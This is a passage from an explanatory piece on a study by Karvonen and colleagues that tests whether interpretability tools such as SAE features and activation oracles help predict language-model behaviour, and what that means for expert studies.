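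In the terms used above, this is a study with three participants and 1,294 trials each. It gives precise results for those three predictors, but Gemini's losses suggest that another reader might respond differently. The study can't show that interpretability researchers would gain nothing from the same tools. Researchers might ask an activation oracle better questions, or know which SAE features to ignore. They might also do worse than the agents, because reading thousands of words of tool output is tiring.

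The result does change what an expert study has to show. If an expert explores a model with SAE features and then predicts its behaviour well, reading the conversation alone may have been enough to make the prediction. Explanations that sound like discoveries need the same check. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, and gave older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In at least 60% of attempts, the models named the same cause within their first three guesses. An expert who says "it memorised the wrong answer" after using a tool could have thought of that explanation without the tool.

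In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviours they studied were mostly simple, and that researchers most need such tools when they can't run the edit and observe the result. They still recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive until the tools pass a test of this kind.

CHIVE could be more useful to expert studies as a source of trials than as a substitute for experts. It produces questions about real behaviour, with measured answers, for about two dollars per investigation, and Karvonen and colleagues have released their questions. An expert thinking aloud could answer 40 of them in under three and a half hours at five minutes each, using a tool for half and only the conversation for the rest.
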